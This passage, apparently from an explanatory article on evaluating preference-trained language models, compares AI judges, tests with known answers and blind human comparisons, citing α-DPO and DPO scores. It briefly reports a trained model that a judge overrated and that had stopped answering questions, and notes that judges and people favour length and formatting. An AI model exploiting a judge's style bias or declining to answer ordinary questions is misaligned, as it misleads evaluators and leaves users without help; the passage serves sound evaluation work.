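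A judge from another company is a better check, but it may share the bias, and GPT-4.1 still overrated Liu and colleagues' chat model. Tests with known right answers don't have this weakness. When Cho and colleagues compared training methods on Mistral 7B, α-DPO scored 32.3 percent on AlpacaEval, against 26.8 for plain DPO, but only 29.3 percent on school maths problems, against 41.8 for DPO. Such tests can also reveal a general loss of ability, which Oh and colleagues sometimes found after training with a weak judge.

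Many of the qualities that preference labels are meant to capture have no right answer, so blind comparisons by people remain the best evidence for them. People like length and formatting too, so the results need the same style controls as an arena leaderboard. Counting words, headings and bullet points before and after training is also useful and takes almost no effort. Reading a hundred of the model's answers is worthwhile too, as this is how Liu and colleagues discovered that their model had stopped answering questions.
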